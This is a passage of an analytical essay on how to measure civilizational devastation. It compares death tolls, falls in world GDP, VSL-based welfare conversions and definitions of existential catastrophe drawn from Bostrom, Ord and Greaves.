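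Another advantage is that this metric doesn't require putting a price on anything. To compare lost output across countries or centuries, economists must value grain, cloth and electricity in a common unit, which gives rich people's losses more weight because they have more to lose. In a second study summarised by NEJM Clinician, researchers estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 62 million people in the world of 2004, 96 per cent of them in low-income countries. That is about 1 per cent of humanity, with each death counted equally. A measure based on world output might show only a very small loss from the same pandemic.

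### Concentration, injury and missing births

A global share counts everyone equally, but it has the drawback that it does not reflect where the victims lived. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates the population of the United States at 342.6 million, and Thomas (2026), in *Where is the EU's population growing the most?*, reports 452 million for the European Union. An event that killed everyone in both places, about 795 million people or 9.6 per cent of humanity, would fall short of a 10 per cent threshold and far short of a 15 per cent one.

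Adding the rest of Europe, including Russia and Britain, and the rest of Northern America brings the total to 1.13 billion, or 13.7 per cent, which would still be 112 million short of Bostrom's benchmark for deaths. According to Worldometer, India has 17.8 per cent of the world's people and China 17.0 per cent, so the death of everyone in either country would meet the benchmark.

Few people would deny that killing everyone on two continents would devastate civilization. The event's death toll would not meet Bostrom's definition, but the event would probably qualify under the other parts of it.

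The global share of deaths can also hide regional devastation in historical cases. Disease and conquest killed about nine-tenths of the indigenous population of the Americas, but on the 48 million estimate this was only 10 per cent of the world population. Reports could give the worst regional share beside the global one. For the 1918 influenza, these would be reportedly a quarter of the people in Samoa and 1 to 5.5 per cent of humanity. Mortality in that pandemic varied more than thirtyfold across the 29 countries in the study of a modern repeat.

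The share killed also does not account for the ages of the dead. In 1918, life expectancy at birth in England and Wales fell by more than ten years, but life expectancy for people in their sixties and seventies did not change, probably because an earlier pandemic had left them with some immunity. A disease that killed the same share of the population, but mostly the very old, would take away far fewer years of life and kill fewer workers and parents. The Lancet Commission's measure, years of healthy life lost, would capture part of this difference.

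The fraction killed doesn't measure harm to survivors. The 1918 influenza virus is thought to have infected over half of humanity. Absences closed schools and businesses, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. A pathogen that blinded a third of the world's people but killed nobody would score zero.

The share killed also leaves out births that never happen. World population was growing by around 13 million a year at the time of the influenza, which was probably the last period in which it shrank, according to Our World in Data. Part of any such fall comes from children the victims would have had, whom an excess-death count omits. The omission matters little for a pandemic that lasts a few months, but it could be decisive for an invention that prevented births. If a virus made everyone infertile, it would kill nobody directly, and the share killed would stay at or near zero until too few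 young people remained to care for the old, yet humanity would die out within about a century.

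## Collapse of world output

A virus that made everyone infertile would barely raise the death toll, but it would eventually shrink the workforce and so reduce world output, which Bostrom's benchmark measures. That benchmark is harder to apply than a death toll because a 50 per cent fall in world GDP can mean several things.

### How prices and population change the size of a fall

Gross domestic product is the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour in it a second time. They also adjust for inflation so that rising prices don't look like rising production.

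To add up countries' output, economists must convert it into one currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates are the rates at which people trade currencies. PPP rates are those at which the same goods would cost the same everywhere. A haircut costs far less in India than in Switzerland, so India's output is larger at PPP than at market rates.

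The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) can decide whether a disaster meets Bostrom's benchmark, which requires world GDP to fall by more than half. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the advanced economies at about 60 per cent of world output at market rates and about 40 per cent at PPP. If a disaster destroyed nine-tenths of their output and no one else's, world GDP would fall by 54 per cent at market rates but only 36 per cent at PPP. If it hit the rest of the world instead, the fall would be 36 per cent at market rates and 54 per cent at PPP. Bostrom doesn't say which method he means. PPP better reflects living standards, while market rates matter more for trade and debt.

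Whether the fall is in total output or output per person also matters. Bostrom uses total GDP, so his output benchmark partly counts deaths a second time. If half of humanity died and each survivor produced as much as before, world GDP would halve while average income stayed the same.

### A fall from today or a loss against a forecast

A loss of output must also be measured against a baseline, which the *Planetary Solvency* matrix leaves unclear. The baseline can be the level output had already reached or the level economists expect it to reach in some future year.

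If world output grows by 2 per cent a year for 50 years, it reaches 2.69 times its present level. A disaster that left output 50 per cent below this path would still leave it 35 per cent above today's level. Output would have to be 81 per cent below the path to be half of today's level.

The climate literature mostly uses the second starting point. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* compares published damage estimates for the same amount of extra warming. After climate losses, the world economy would still grow by almost 300 per cent under the mildest estimate and by 125 per cent under the harshest. Output under the harshest estimate would be more than 40 per cent lower than under the mildest, but still over twice today's level.

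Bostrom evidently means a fall from a level already reached. In a note, he writes that a 50 per cent drop would be larger than any in recorded history. His example is the Great Depression, which he says cut world GDP by 15 per cent at most, with most of the loss recovered a few years later. He adds that some models suggest the Depression also did lasting damage to trade, which would have left the world poorer than it might have been, but he doesn't include this in the 15 per cent.

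### The actuaries' 50 per cent

The best-known claim that world output might halve is in *Planetary Solvency*, which says climate change could cost 50 per cent of GDP between 2070 and 2090. The figure comes from an earlier paper, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which the IFoA and the University of Exeter published in 2023. The actuaries worried that financial firms were reporting almost no losses from 3°C of warming, which some firms showed as their best outcome.

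They used a reverse stress test, in which an analyst begins with a failure and works backwards to what would cause it. The calculation has three steps:

1. They assumed that at some temperature the economy stops functioning altogether and GDP losses reach 100 per cent. They tried 4, 5 and 6°C.
2. They drew an S-shaped (logistic) curve from small losses at low warming up to total loss at that temperature. At 3°C, the curve that ends at 6°C gives a loss of about 30 per cent, and the curve that ends at 4°C gives about 80 per cent.
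3. They assumed warming of about 0.3°C per decade, which means 3°C by 2080, and read off when the loss would reach 50 per cent. The answer was between 2070 and 2090, depending on the curve.

The twenty years are therefore a range of uncertainty about the date, but the wording in later publications suggests otherwise. In the IFoA (2025) press release, Sandy Trust uses the word "contraction", which sounds like an economy shrinking by half over two decades. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) refers to a 50 per cent drop later in the century, and IEMA's *Climate crisis could wipe 50% off global GDP* describes GDP being "cut in half".

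The derivation supports the milder reading. Such curves conventionally give the share of output lost relative to a world without the damage, and the actuaries plotted theirs on the same axes as the standard curve they were criticising. They also proposed measuring losses against a new baseline of a world that achieves net zero emissions. If projected output grows 2 per cent a year from 2025, a 50 per cent loss against that path would leave output 22 per cent above its 2025 level in 2070, or 81 per cent above it in 2090, and neither case would meet Bostrom's benchmark.

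The harsher reading also has some support. Trust and colleagues complain that standard assessments let the economy keep growing in a "hothouse world" and treat a recession as impossible however bad the climate shocks are. They probably do expect output to fall. But they never state a baseline for the 50 per cent, and their calculation includes no growth rate from which to work out a fall from the present level.

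If output grows by 2 per cent a year, the result depends heavily on the temperature at which total collapse is assumed. Without climate damage, output in 2080 would be 2.97 times its 2025 level. The curve that reaches total collapse at 6°C would reduce this to about 2.1 times, and the curve that reaches it at 4°C would reduce it to 0.59 times. The latter is a fall of 41 per cent from 2025, and a larger one from the peak in between. Output on that curve would then keep falling towards zero and pass Bostrom's cutoff soon afterwards.

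The figure's main weakness is that it assumes total collapse. The actuaries acknowledge that they did not model the individual risks, and suggest 80 or 90 per cent as alternative end points if some people survive and adapt. The result shows when losses would reach half if the economy were bound to fail at a certain temperature, but it is not evidence that the economy would fail at that temperature. The University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* nevertheless says the team "predicted" the loss.

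The figure is also hard to compare with others. Trust and colleagues set it beside estimates for 3°C of warming by 2100, but in the original calculation warming reaches 3°C about twenty years earlier. They defend relying on the most severe numbers as prudent, since an analyst can lower the highest estimate once evidence shows it is too high. This may be a sensible rule for deciding how much protection to put in place, but it doesn't produce a best estimate.

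The actuaries' case against the usual models is stronger. Many economists assume that damage rises with the square of the temperature change, which gives only modest losses even at 5°C. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* argues that other curves fit the data equally well and give much larger losses. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises research in which curves informed by expert opinion put the damage at 43 to 88 per cent for 3 to 4°C. In that research, past disasters could not show which curve was right, and no past data can, because nobody has observed a world that warm.

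Economists also disagree about whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Losses from slower growth compound, so they become much larger. In one comparison that the actuaries cite, a method in which heat affects only the level of output gives a 10 per cent loss by 2100, while one in which it also slows growth gives 63 per cent. The gap is smaller in 2050, when the losses are 2 and 10 per cent.

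One mainstream projection, that GDP would be about a third lower in 2100, rested on a paper by Kotz and colleagues. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 after other economists traced much of the effect to faulty data for Uzbekistan. The 50 per cent figure does not depend on that paper.

*Parasol Lost* also cites a scenario that is more clearly a fall in actual output. The UK's Climate Financial Risk Forum, a group of regulators and financial firms, suggested that a severe but plausible combination of climate and nature shocks could shrink world GDP by 15 to 20 per cent over five years. That would be at least as deep as the Great Depression, but well short of a 50 per cent loss.

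### Falls that have happened

The economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa compiled the standard collection of economic disasters in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008). They looked for falls of at least 10 per cent in a country's output or consumption per person, measured from peak to trough, and found about 150 in output. The average fall was a little over 20 per cent and took about three and a half years. A country had a roughly 3.5 per cent chance of entering one each year. Many of the worst happened during the world wars.

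The table compares some of the largest national falls in output with the two worldwide ones. The national figures are rounded from common estimates by economic historians and the World Bank. The wartime figures are for output per person, and the others are for total output.

| Fall | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| World, Great Depression | 15 per cent or less | Mostly recovered within a few years |
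| United States, 1929–1933 | Over 25 per cent | Back to the 1929 level by about 1936 |
| Germany, 1944–1946 | About two-thirds | Below half for about three years; recovered by the mid-1950s |
| Japan, 1943–1945 | About half | Recovered by the mid-1950s |
| Russia, 1990–1998 | About 40 per cent | Recovered by about 2007 |
| Ukraine, 1990–1999 | About 60 per cent | Below half for about eight years; never fully recovered |
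| Georgia and Moldova, from 1990 | 65 to 75 per cent | Below half for about twelve years |
| World, 2020 | About 3 per cent | Recovered in 2021 |

Of these, only Georgia and Moldova would pass a national version of Bostrom's test. Their figures probably exaggerate the collapse, because Soviet statistics counted goods that few people wanted and later statistics missed much informal work. Even so, both countries went through war and severe hardship, close to what Bostrom describes, and both still exist as functioning states. But they had neighbours to trade with, places to emigrate to and foreign aid, which a world whose output had halved would not have.

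Growth elsewhere partly offsets national collapses in world output. While German and Japanese output was collapsing in the Second World War, the United States was producing far more than it had before the war. World GDP would halve only if most large economies collapsed at the same time and did not recover quickly, so the frequency of national disasters is weak evidence of how likely a halving is.

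### The year to which a halving would return the world

A halving sounds like the end of modern life, but economic growth has been fast enough that half of today's output is still a recent level. The World Bank publishes world growth at market exchange rates and the IMF publishes it at PPP. Working backwards from 2026 with their annual rates gives roughly these years:

| | Market exchange rates | PPP |
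|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2002 | 2005 |
| Output per person | Mid-1980s | Mid-1990s |

The per-person figures are earlier because the world's population has grown from 6.3 billion in 2002 to about 8.3 billion now. They are calculated for a disaster that kills nobody. If the disaster also killed many people, the survivors' average income would fall by less than half.

Halving world output would return income to its 1985 level, but the harm would be greater than that level suggests. People in 1985 had homes, debts, jobs and supply chains suited to their income. After a halving, the loss would fall on people who had planned for twice as much, and some of them would lose everything. Still, the world of 1985 was not devastated, which is some reason not to treat a halving as equivalent to more than a billion deaths if the losses were shared fairly evenly and food kept reaching people.

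### Measuring "more than a decade"

Bostrom requires the reduction to last more than a decade, and this too can be read in at least two ways. Output might have to stay below half of its old level that whole time, or it might only have to fall by more than half and then take over ten years to recover fully.

Suppose output falls by 60 per cent and then grows by 5 per cent a year. It passes half of its old level in under five years but takes nearly nineteen to recover fully. The event counts as devastation if its duration is measured until full recovery, but not if it is measured only until output passes half of its old level. The second reading fits Bostrom's wording better, since the reduction of more than 50 per cent has to last.

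On the first reading, the size of the initial fall required depends on the speed of recovery. If output then grows by 5 per cent a year, it stays below half its earlier level for ten years only if the initial fall exceeds 69 per cent. With 2 per cent growth, a fall of 59 per cent is enough. The 50 per cent figure applies only if the economy doesn't recover at all. Barro and Ursúa's peak-to-trough falls can't show whether a disaster would meet the threshold, because they don't cover the recovery.

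If losses were measured against a projected path, the duration clause would exclude far fewer collapses. An economy that loses output and then resumes its old growth rate stays below the old path permanently. Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa estimated in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013) that countries later regain only about half of the consumption they lose in disasters. On this evidence, much of the loss from any very deep collapse would last more than ten years relative to that path, even if output quickly passed its old peak.

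The clause also means that nobody could say for certain whether a collapse had met the output benchmark until ten years afterward, whereas a death toll can pass its cutoff in months.

### Fifteen per cent dead, and output

An event that meets Bostrom's death benchmark need not come near the output one. A standard model makes output depend on capital (machines, buildings and roads), labour, and productivity:

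*output = productivity × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)*

In a model where output scales with the number of workers to the power of two-thirds, killing 15 per cent of workers and changing nothing else reduces output to about 90 per cent of its old level. Output per survivor rises by nearly 6 per cent, because each has more land and equipment to work with. Something like this happened in England after the Black Death, when wages rose because labourers were scarce. In this model, about 65 per cent of workers would have to die for deaths alone to halve output.

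Real disasters also frighten people, close borders and break supply chains, which the model leaves out. Barro, Ursúa and Joanna Weng (2020) estimated that the 1918 influenza, which on their figures killed 2.1 per cent of humanity, cut output per person by about 6 per cent in a typical country. If the damage grew in proportion, a pandemic that killed 15 per cent would cut output per person by 43 per cent, and with 15 per cent fewer people total output would fall by 51 per cent, just over Bostrom's cutoff for depth. But this extrapolates to a death rate seven times that of 1918, and to meet his definition output would also have to stay that low for more than a decade. A pandemic that left farms, factories and power stations intact would probably not depress output for that long.

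### What output leaves out

GDP weights goods and services by price, and necessities can be very cheap. Agriculture makes up only about 4 per cent of world GDP. If every harvest failed, billions of people would starve, but the direct loss would be that 4 per cent, which is in the lowest band of the *Planetary Solvency* matrix. The rest of the economy would collapse soon afterwards, so GDP would reflect the disaster, but late. Some climate estimates have the same fault. According to Trust and colleagues, the 2 per cent loss often quoted for 3°C of warming leaves out 87 per cent of the economy, on the assumption that climate change would hardly affect those sectors.

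GDP also doesn't show whose income is lost. The poorest half of humanity receives roughly 8 per cent of world income, so if they lost all of it, world output would fall by about 8 per cent. The richest tenth receives about half, so a disaster that wiped out only their incomes would come close to Bostrom's cutoff. Subsistence farmers count for very little because statisticians can only estimate the value of food that nobody sells.

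GDP measures what a society produces in a year, not the people, knowledge and equipment it produces with. Bombing a bridge does not directly reduce GDP, and rebuilding it adds to GDP. Weapons also count as output, which is partly why wartime American GDP looked so healthy. Germany recovered from a fall of about two-thirds within roughly a decade, partly because its engineers, its institutional knowledge and much of its industrial equipment had survived. A disaster that caused the same fall by killing engineers and destroying records would look identical in the first year's figures, but recovery might take generations.

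## Putting deaths and lost output on one scale

Bostrom does not supply the exchange rate between lives and output needed to apply "at least as bad as" to a disaster that both kills people and cuts output. Economists derive one by treating two harms as equal if they reduce total wellbeing by the same amount, an approach called welfare equivalence.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so their VSL is $10 million. Researchers infer the VSL from surveys and from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job.

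*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that most estimates of the value of a statistical life are 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption (everything they will spend on goods and services), with an average of about 7. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

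The value of a statistical life (VSL) can be several times a person's lifetime consumption because it is based on small risks, and people pay for small reductions in risk by giving up the things they value least. It can't simply be scaled up to large risks. If the VSL is 7 times lifetime consumption, multiplying it by a 15 per cent chance of death gives 105 per cent of lifetime consumption, which is more than anyone has. One study that Martin and Pindyck cite found a VSL of about $8.4 million, but estimated that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

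### How wellbeing depends on consumption

Losing the first tenth of an income hurts less than losing the last tenth, so the conversion also needs a rule for how wellbeing changes with consumption. The simplest common rule is log utility, in which wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Equal percentage changes then matter equally, so a fall from $2,000 a year to $1,000 reduces a person's wellbeing as much as a fall from $100,000 to $50,000. Surveys of life satisfaction in different countries fit this pattern fairly well.

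Under log utility, halving a person's consumption for a year lowers their wellbeing by ln 2, or about 0.69. One unit is the wellbeing that a year's usual consumption would provide if every dollar mattered as much as the first dollar lost. Losing half a year's consumption lowers wellbeing by more than 0.5 because each dollar lost matters more than the one before.

Many economists think that losses reduce welfare more than log utility implies. They describe the curvature of utility with a number called η (eta), which is 1 for log utility, and Martin and Pindyck give a usual range of 2 to 5. A year of halved consumption reduces welfare by 1.0 unit if η is 2, 1.5 if it is 3, and 2.3 if it is 4.

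Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, estimate how much of one year's consumption society should be willing to give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. Their approximate answer is the death rate, times the years of life each victim loses, times the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With a death rate of 0.81 per cent, 14.5 years lost per victim and a value of 6, this comes to about 70 per cent of a year's consumption. When they allowed for curvature (η = 2), so that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, the answer fell to 41 per cent.

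### Martin and Pindyck's conversion

Martin and Pindyck wanted to compare disasters that kill people with disasters that make people poorer. Their method has three steps:

1. They use the VSL to work out how much wellbeing a death destroys.
2. They find the fall in consumption that would cost a living person the same amount. If the VSL is 7 times lifetime consumption and η is 2, death is as bad as losing 87.5 per cent of one's consumption for good.
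3. They apply that loss to the share of people killed, and find the fall in everybody's consumption that would reduce total wellbeing equally.

If *f* is the share killed, *s* is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption, and *d* is the equivalent fall in consumption, the result is

*d = 1 − [1 + s × f × (η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))*

If *s* is 7 and η is 2, a catastrophe that kills 5 per cent of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. One that kills 10 per cent is as bad as a 41 per cent fall. If η is 4 instead, the equivalent falls are 21 and 31 per cent.

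Martin and Pindyck don't work out the case where 15 per cent of people die, but their formula equates it to a 51 per cent fall in consumption when η is 2 and a 38 per cent fall when η is 4. The first figure almost exactly matches Bostrom's benchmark for lost output. However, consumption in their model never recovers, whereas Bostrom requires output to stay down for only a little over a decade. On these assumptions, his two percentages match only if the economic loss is permanent.

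They also estimated that people would permanently give up about 10 per cent of their consumption to remove the threat of pandemics, assuming one every 50 years on average and a typical death toll of 4 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent of this amount was due to the separate risk of economic disasters, because people who may become poorer have more to lose from any further harm. The costs of the two dangers therefore can't be added together.

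The weakest part of the method is that it values mass death with a VSL estimated from tiny risks. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that their preferred figure values the American population at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of American output. They conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save large numbers of lives. With a VSL of only 3 times lifetime consumption, killing 15 per cent of the population is as bad as a permanent 31 per cent fall in consumption when η is 2.

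### A worked comparison

The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. It uses log utility, and assumes that halving output halves everyone's consumption and kills nobody. The cost per person over *T* years is

*T × ln 2*

For ten years this is 6.9. Killing a share *f* of humanity, when each victim would have lived another *L* years and each year is worth *v* years of consumption, costs an average per person of

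*f × L × v*

If *f* is 0.15, *L* is 40 and *v* is 5, the loss is 30, more than four times the loss from the ten-year halving. On these assumptions, the halving is as bad as killing about 3.5 per cent of humanity, and it would have to last about 43 years to be as bad as killing 15 per cent. By then most of the loss would fall on people who are children today or not yet born.

The result depends heavily on *v*. Hall and colleagues use 6 as their benchmark and test values from 5 to 7. They start from an official American figure of $7.4 million per life in 2006 and spread it over 40 remaining years, which gives $185,000 a year, or about 6 times average consumption at the time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes *v*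 about 4.5, and the range he tests corresponds to values from 2.3 to 6.8. The Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million gives about 5.9 by the same method.

Some figures imply a much higher *v*. The economist Robin Hanson complained on his blog Overcoming Bias that valuing each COVID-19 death at $7 million, when victims lost an average of 9.2 years of life, made a year of life worth 12.1 years of income, which he called "crazy high". Analysts had wrongly applied a figure for middle-aged people to victims who were mostly old. Most of the more careful estimates of *v* fall between 3 and 7.

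The table shows how the comparison changes with *v* and η. Each cell gives the share of humanity whose death is as bad as a ten-year halving, followed by how long a halving must last to be as bad as the death of 15 per cent.

| Value of a year of life | Log utility (η = 1) | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of consumption | 5.8 per cent; 26 years | 8.3 per cent; 18 years | 19.4 per cent; 8 years |
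| 5 years of consumption | 3.5 per cent; 43 years | 5.0 per cent; 30 years | 11.7 per cent; 13 years |
| 7 years of consumption | 2.5 per cent; 61 years | 3.6 per cent; 42 years | 8.3 per cent; 18 years |

In eight of the nine cells, killing 15 per cent of the population is worse than halving output for ten years. The exception combines a low value of life with a strong aversion to losses. The two harms are almost exactly equal when η is 4 and *v* is 4. Neither value is absurd, but few of the estimates above support both.

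Of these assumptions, log utility treats losses as the least severe but puts the highest value on gains. In an earlier paper on AI, Jones weighed the chance of much faster economic growth against the risk of extinction, and found that models with log utility were "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". In those models, large gains in consumption could justify a considerable risk of death. So although log utility makes a halving look mild here, it does not always favour lives over money.

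The same arithmetic applies to mixed cases, such as the earlier example of a war that kills 10 per cent of humanity and cuts world output by 40 per cent for thirty years. With *v* at 5 and log utility, the loss from the deaths is 20. Fewer people share the remaining output, so each survivor's consumption falls by a third, which adds a loss of about 11 per person in the original population. The total of 31 is slightly more than the loss from killing 15 per cent, so the war would count as devastation.

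### What the conversion leaves out

The calculation assumes that halving the economy kills nobody, which is unlikely. Researchers have estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in the 1990s, when output fell by about 40 per cent, than would have died at 1991 death rates. That is nearly 2 per cent of the population. The fall in output doesn't explain all of these deaths, because heavy drinking caused many of them and the collapse of the Soviet state did other damage too. American death rates, by contrast, fell during the Great Depression.

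To close the gap between 3.5 and 15 per cent, the collapse would have to kill about 11.5 per cent of humanity, or 950 million people. Over ten years that would be 95 million extra deaths a year, on top of the 64 million people who die each year now. A worldwide collapse that stopped the trade in food and fertiliser might do this, but it would already cause most of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's benchmark.

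Deaths also make survivors poorer, but this changes the comparison much less. Even if a pandemic that killed 15 per cent cut the survivors' consumption by 43 per cent for two years, the extra loss would be about 1, compared with 30 for the deaths.

How the loss is shared matters more. If people started with equal incomes, and half of them lost three-quarters of their consumption while the rest lost a quarter, total consumption would still halve, but the average welfare loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.84 a year. Ten years of this would be as bad as killing 4.2 per cent of the population. But output can halve without consumption halving at once. Hall and colleagues note that a society can cut investment to spread the loss over time, though it will have less equipment to produce with later.

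The comparison also depends on the victims' ages. COVID-19 victims would have lived another 14.5 years on average, according to Hall and colleagues. If a disease killed 15 per cent of humanity and its victims had the same number of years left, a halving of output would be as bad after about 16 years instead of 43. However, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments not to adjust the VSL for age, because the evidence for doing so is too weak.

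The money value placed on a death also differs greatly between countries. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* puts the average VSL at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones. If analysts added up these values, 100 million deaths in the United States would count for about eight times as much as 100 million deaths in poorer countries. The OECD recommends separate national values as the default, but says a single value may be more appropriate for policies that affect several countries, such as those on climate change. The method can matter as much as the country. OHE's *Two numbers, one decision*, from a British health-economics institute, reports that the VSL and the social cost of carbon, a measure of the damage done by emissions, can give values for the same deaths that differ by a factor of about ten.

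The worked comparison avoids part of this problem because it measures each person's loss against their own consumption and uses one *v* for everybody. Using one *v* would be correct if the VSL rose in proportion to income, as the OECD assumes by default. The OECD also recommends testing a steeper relationship for poorer countries. Under that relationship, *v* would be 2.2 instead of 5 in a country with a fifth of the reference income, and a ten-year halving would be as bad for its people as killing nearly 8 per cent of them.

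Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that the station should interrupt the broadcast to free him, however many people are watching, because no number of small losses can outweigh his pain. By similar reasoning, the lost luxuries of billions of people could never outweigh a death. This reasoning has less force against a halving of output that leaves poor people hungry, since that seriously harms each of them. Someone who holds this view can still use Bostrom's benchmarks separately, but has no general way to decide whether a disaster that combines deaths and lost output is as bad as either benchmark.

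### Whether the two benchmarks are equally bad

Bostrom's two benchmarks are the death of 15 per cent of humanity and a halving of world GDP that lasts more than ten years. On most reasonable assumptions, a halving that lasts just over ten years and kills few people is much less bad than the death of 15 per cent of humanity. The two come close only if the halving lasts several decades, kills hundreds of millions of people, or hurts survivors far more than log utility implies.

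A disaster qualifies if it is as bad as either threshold, so anyone who accepts log utility and a *v* of 5 should count any event that kills about 3.5 per cent of humanity, or 290 million people today, as civilizational devastation. By the highest estimates, the Second World War killed 3.7 per cent, so it would qualify on deaths alone. Bostrom clearly did not intend this, since he set his bar well above that war. On the same assumptions, keeping 15 per cent as the real threshold for deaths would require raising the output threshold to a halving that lasts about 43 years.

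## Loss of humanity's long-run potential

Death tolls and output figures measure harm to people who live during a disaster or soon after it. Some philosophers instead measure how much a disaster reduces humanity's long-run potential. By this metric, an event that kills nobody can be worse than one that kills half of humanity. The concept of existential catastrophe uses this metric, as does the x-VWH, the stricter version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

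### From Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, whereas a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide recession does not qualify, nor does a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which Bostrom called extremely horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

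Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified that extinction must be premature and that the potential in question is for "desirable future development". If humanity died out after achieving most of what it could, this would not be a catastrophe. He also divided existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction happens before humanity reaches technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.
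- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- In flawed realization, humanity reaches it in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value, for example if machines without consciousness replace people.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He did not mention extinction separately because it obviously destroys that potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

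*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses an example to explain why dystopia belongs on the list. In the example, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everybody dies. Most of the damage happens when the regime takes over, because after that humanity has no good future left to lose. A takeover like this might involve few deaths and no fall in output, so it could fail to meet either threshold in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

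Conversely, a vast disaster does not qualify if humanity fully recovers. Suppose a pandemic killed half of humanity, and the survivors restored the population, its knowledge and its institutions within 300 years. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. The pandemic's deaths and the births it prevented would together amount to well under a thousandth of 1 per cent of that total.

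### Greaves's candidate definitions

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines how to make these definitions precise, starting with the simplest candidate, human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify "premature" extinction. Extinction also need not be bad if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species or is replaced by beings with similar intelligence and capacity for feeling.

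She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This is still too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship and a war whose survivors never rebuild. To include them, she treats extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad. Bostrom's definition of devastation similarly counts events "at least as bad as" its benchmarks, which are much lower.

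The next candidate defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. One drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened, since a dictatorship that looks permanent might fall. Another is that trivial acts could count as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across a road might change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but not clearly wrong.

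Using expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, avoids the problem. Nobody has reason to think that helping a stranger makes dictatorship more likely, so helping one doesn't lower the expected value of the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a definition of this kind, but Greaves points out that it needs an account of whose probabilities to use and what "brings about" means.

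A fall in the future's expected value can't mean that observers become more pessimistic, because extinction leaves no observers. Greaves tries comparing the expected value on present evidence with the expected value conditional on the event having happened. Her counterexample is a world dictatorship whose subjects hope to overthrow it, although the inner circle knows that the regime's technology makes it permanent. If the subjects discovered this, their estimate of the future's value would collapse. By this test, the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, although it is only evidence of one.

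She amends the definition again so that it includes only what the event would cause, using a method called counterfactual imaging. The discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent, so it no longer counts, but the takeover still does. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

*EV now − EV if C happened > α × (EV now − EV if humanity went extinct at once)*

where EV is the expected value of the future and α (alpha) is a large fraction below 1.

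Defining a catastrophe by the loss of expected value causes some trouble with past events. If everyone has known for years that a dictatorship is permanent, the present expected value already reflects it, so assuming the takeover lowers it no further. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence people had before it happened. Another option is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows, and measure how far expected value falls over time. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever actually happens always had a chance of 1, so the chances would have to come from a higher-level theory, such as a theory of politics. It is unclear which theory to use, and Greaves mildly prefers probabilities based on evidence.

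Greaves also examines the definitions that Bostrom and Ord use, which refer to humanity's "potential". If "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything can reduce it, because a tiny chance of recovery almost always remains. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. If it means the expected value assuming humanity does the best it can, the definitions leave out many of the dictatorships that worry people, which are dangerous because humanity probably won't act well. That leaves expected value without that assumption, so she thinks it clearer to drop the word "potential".

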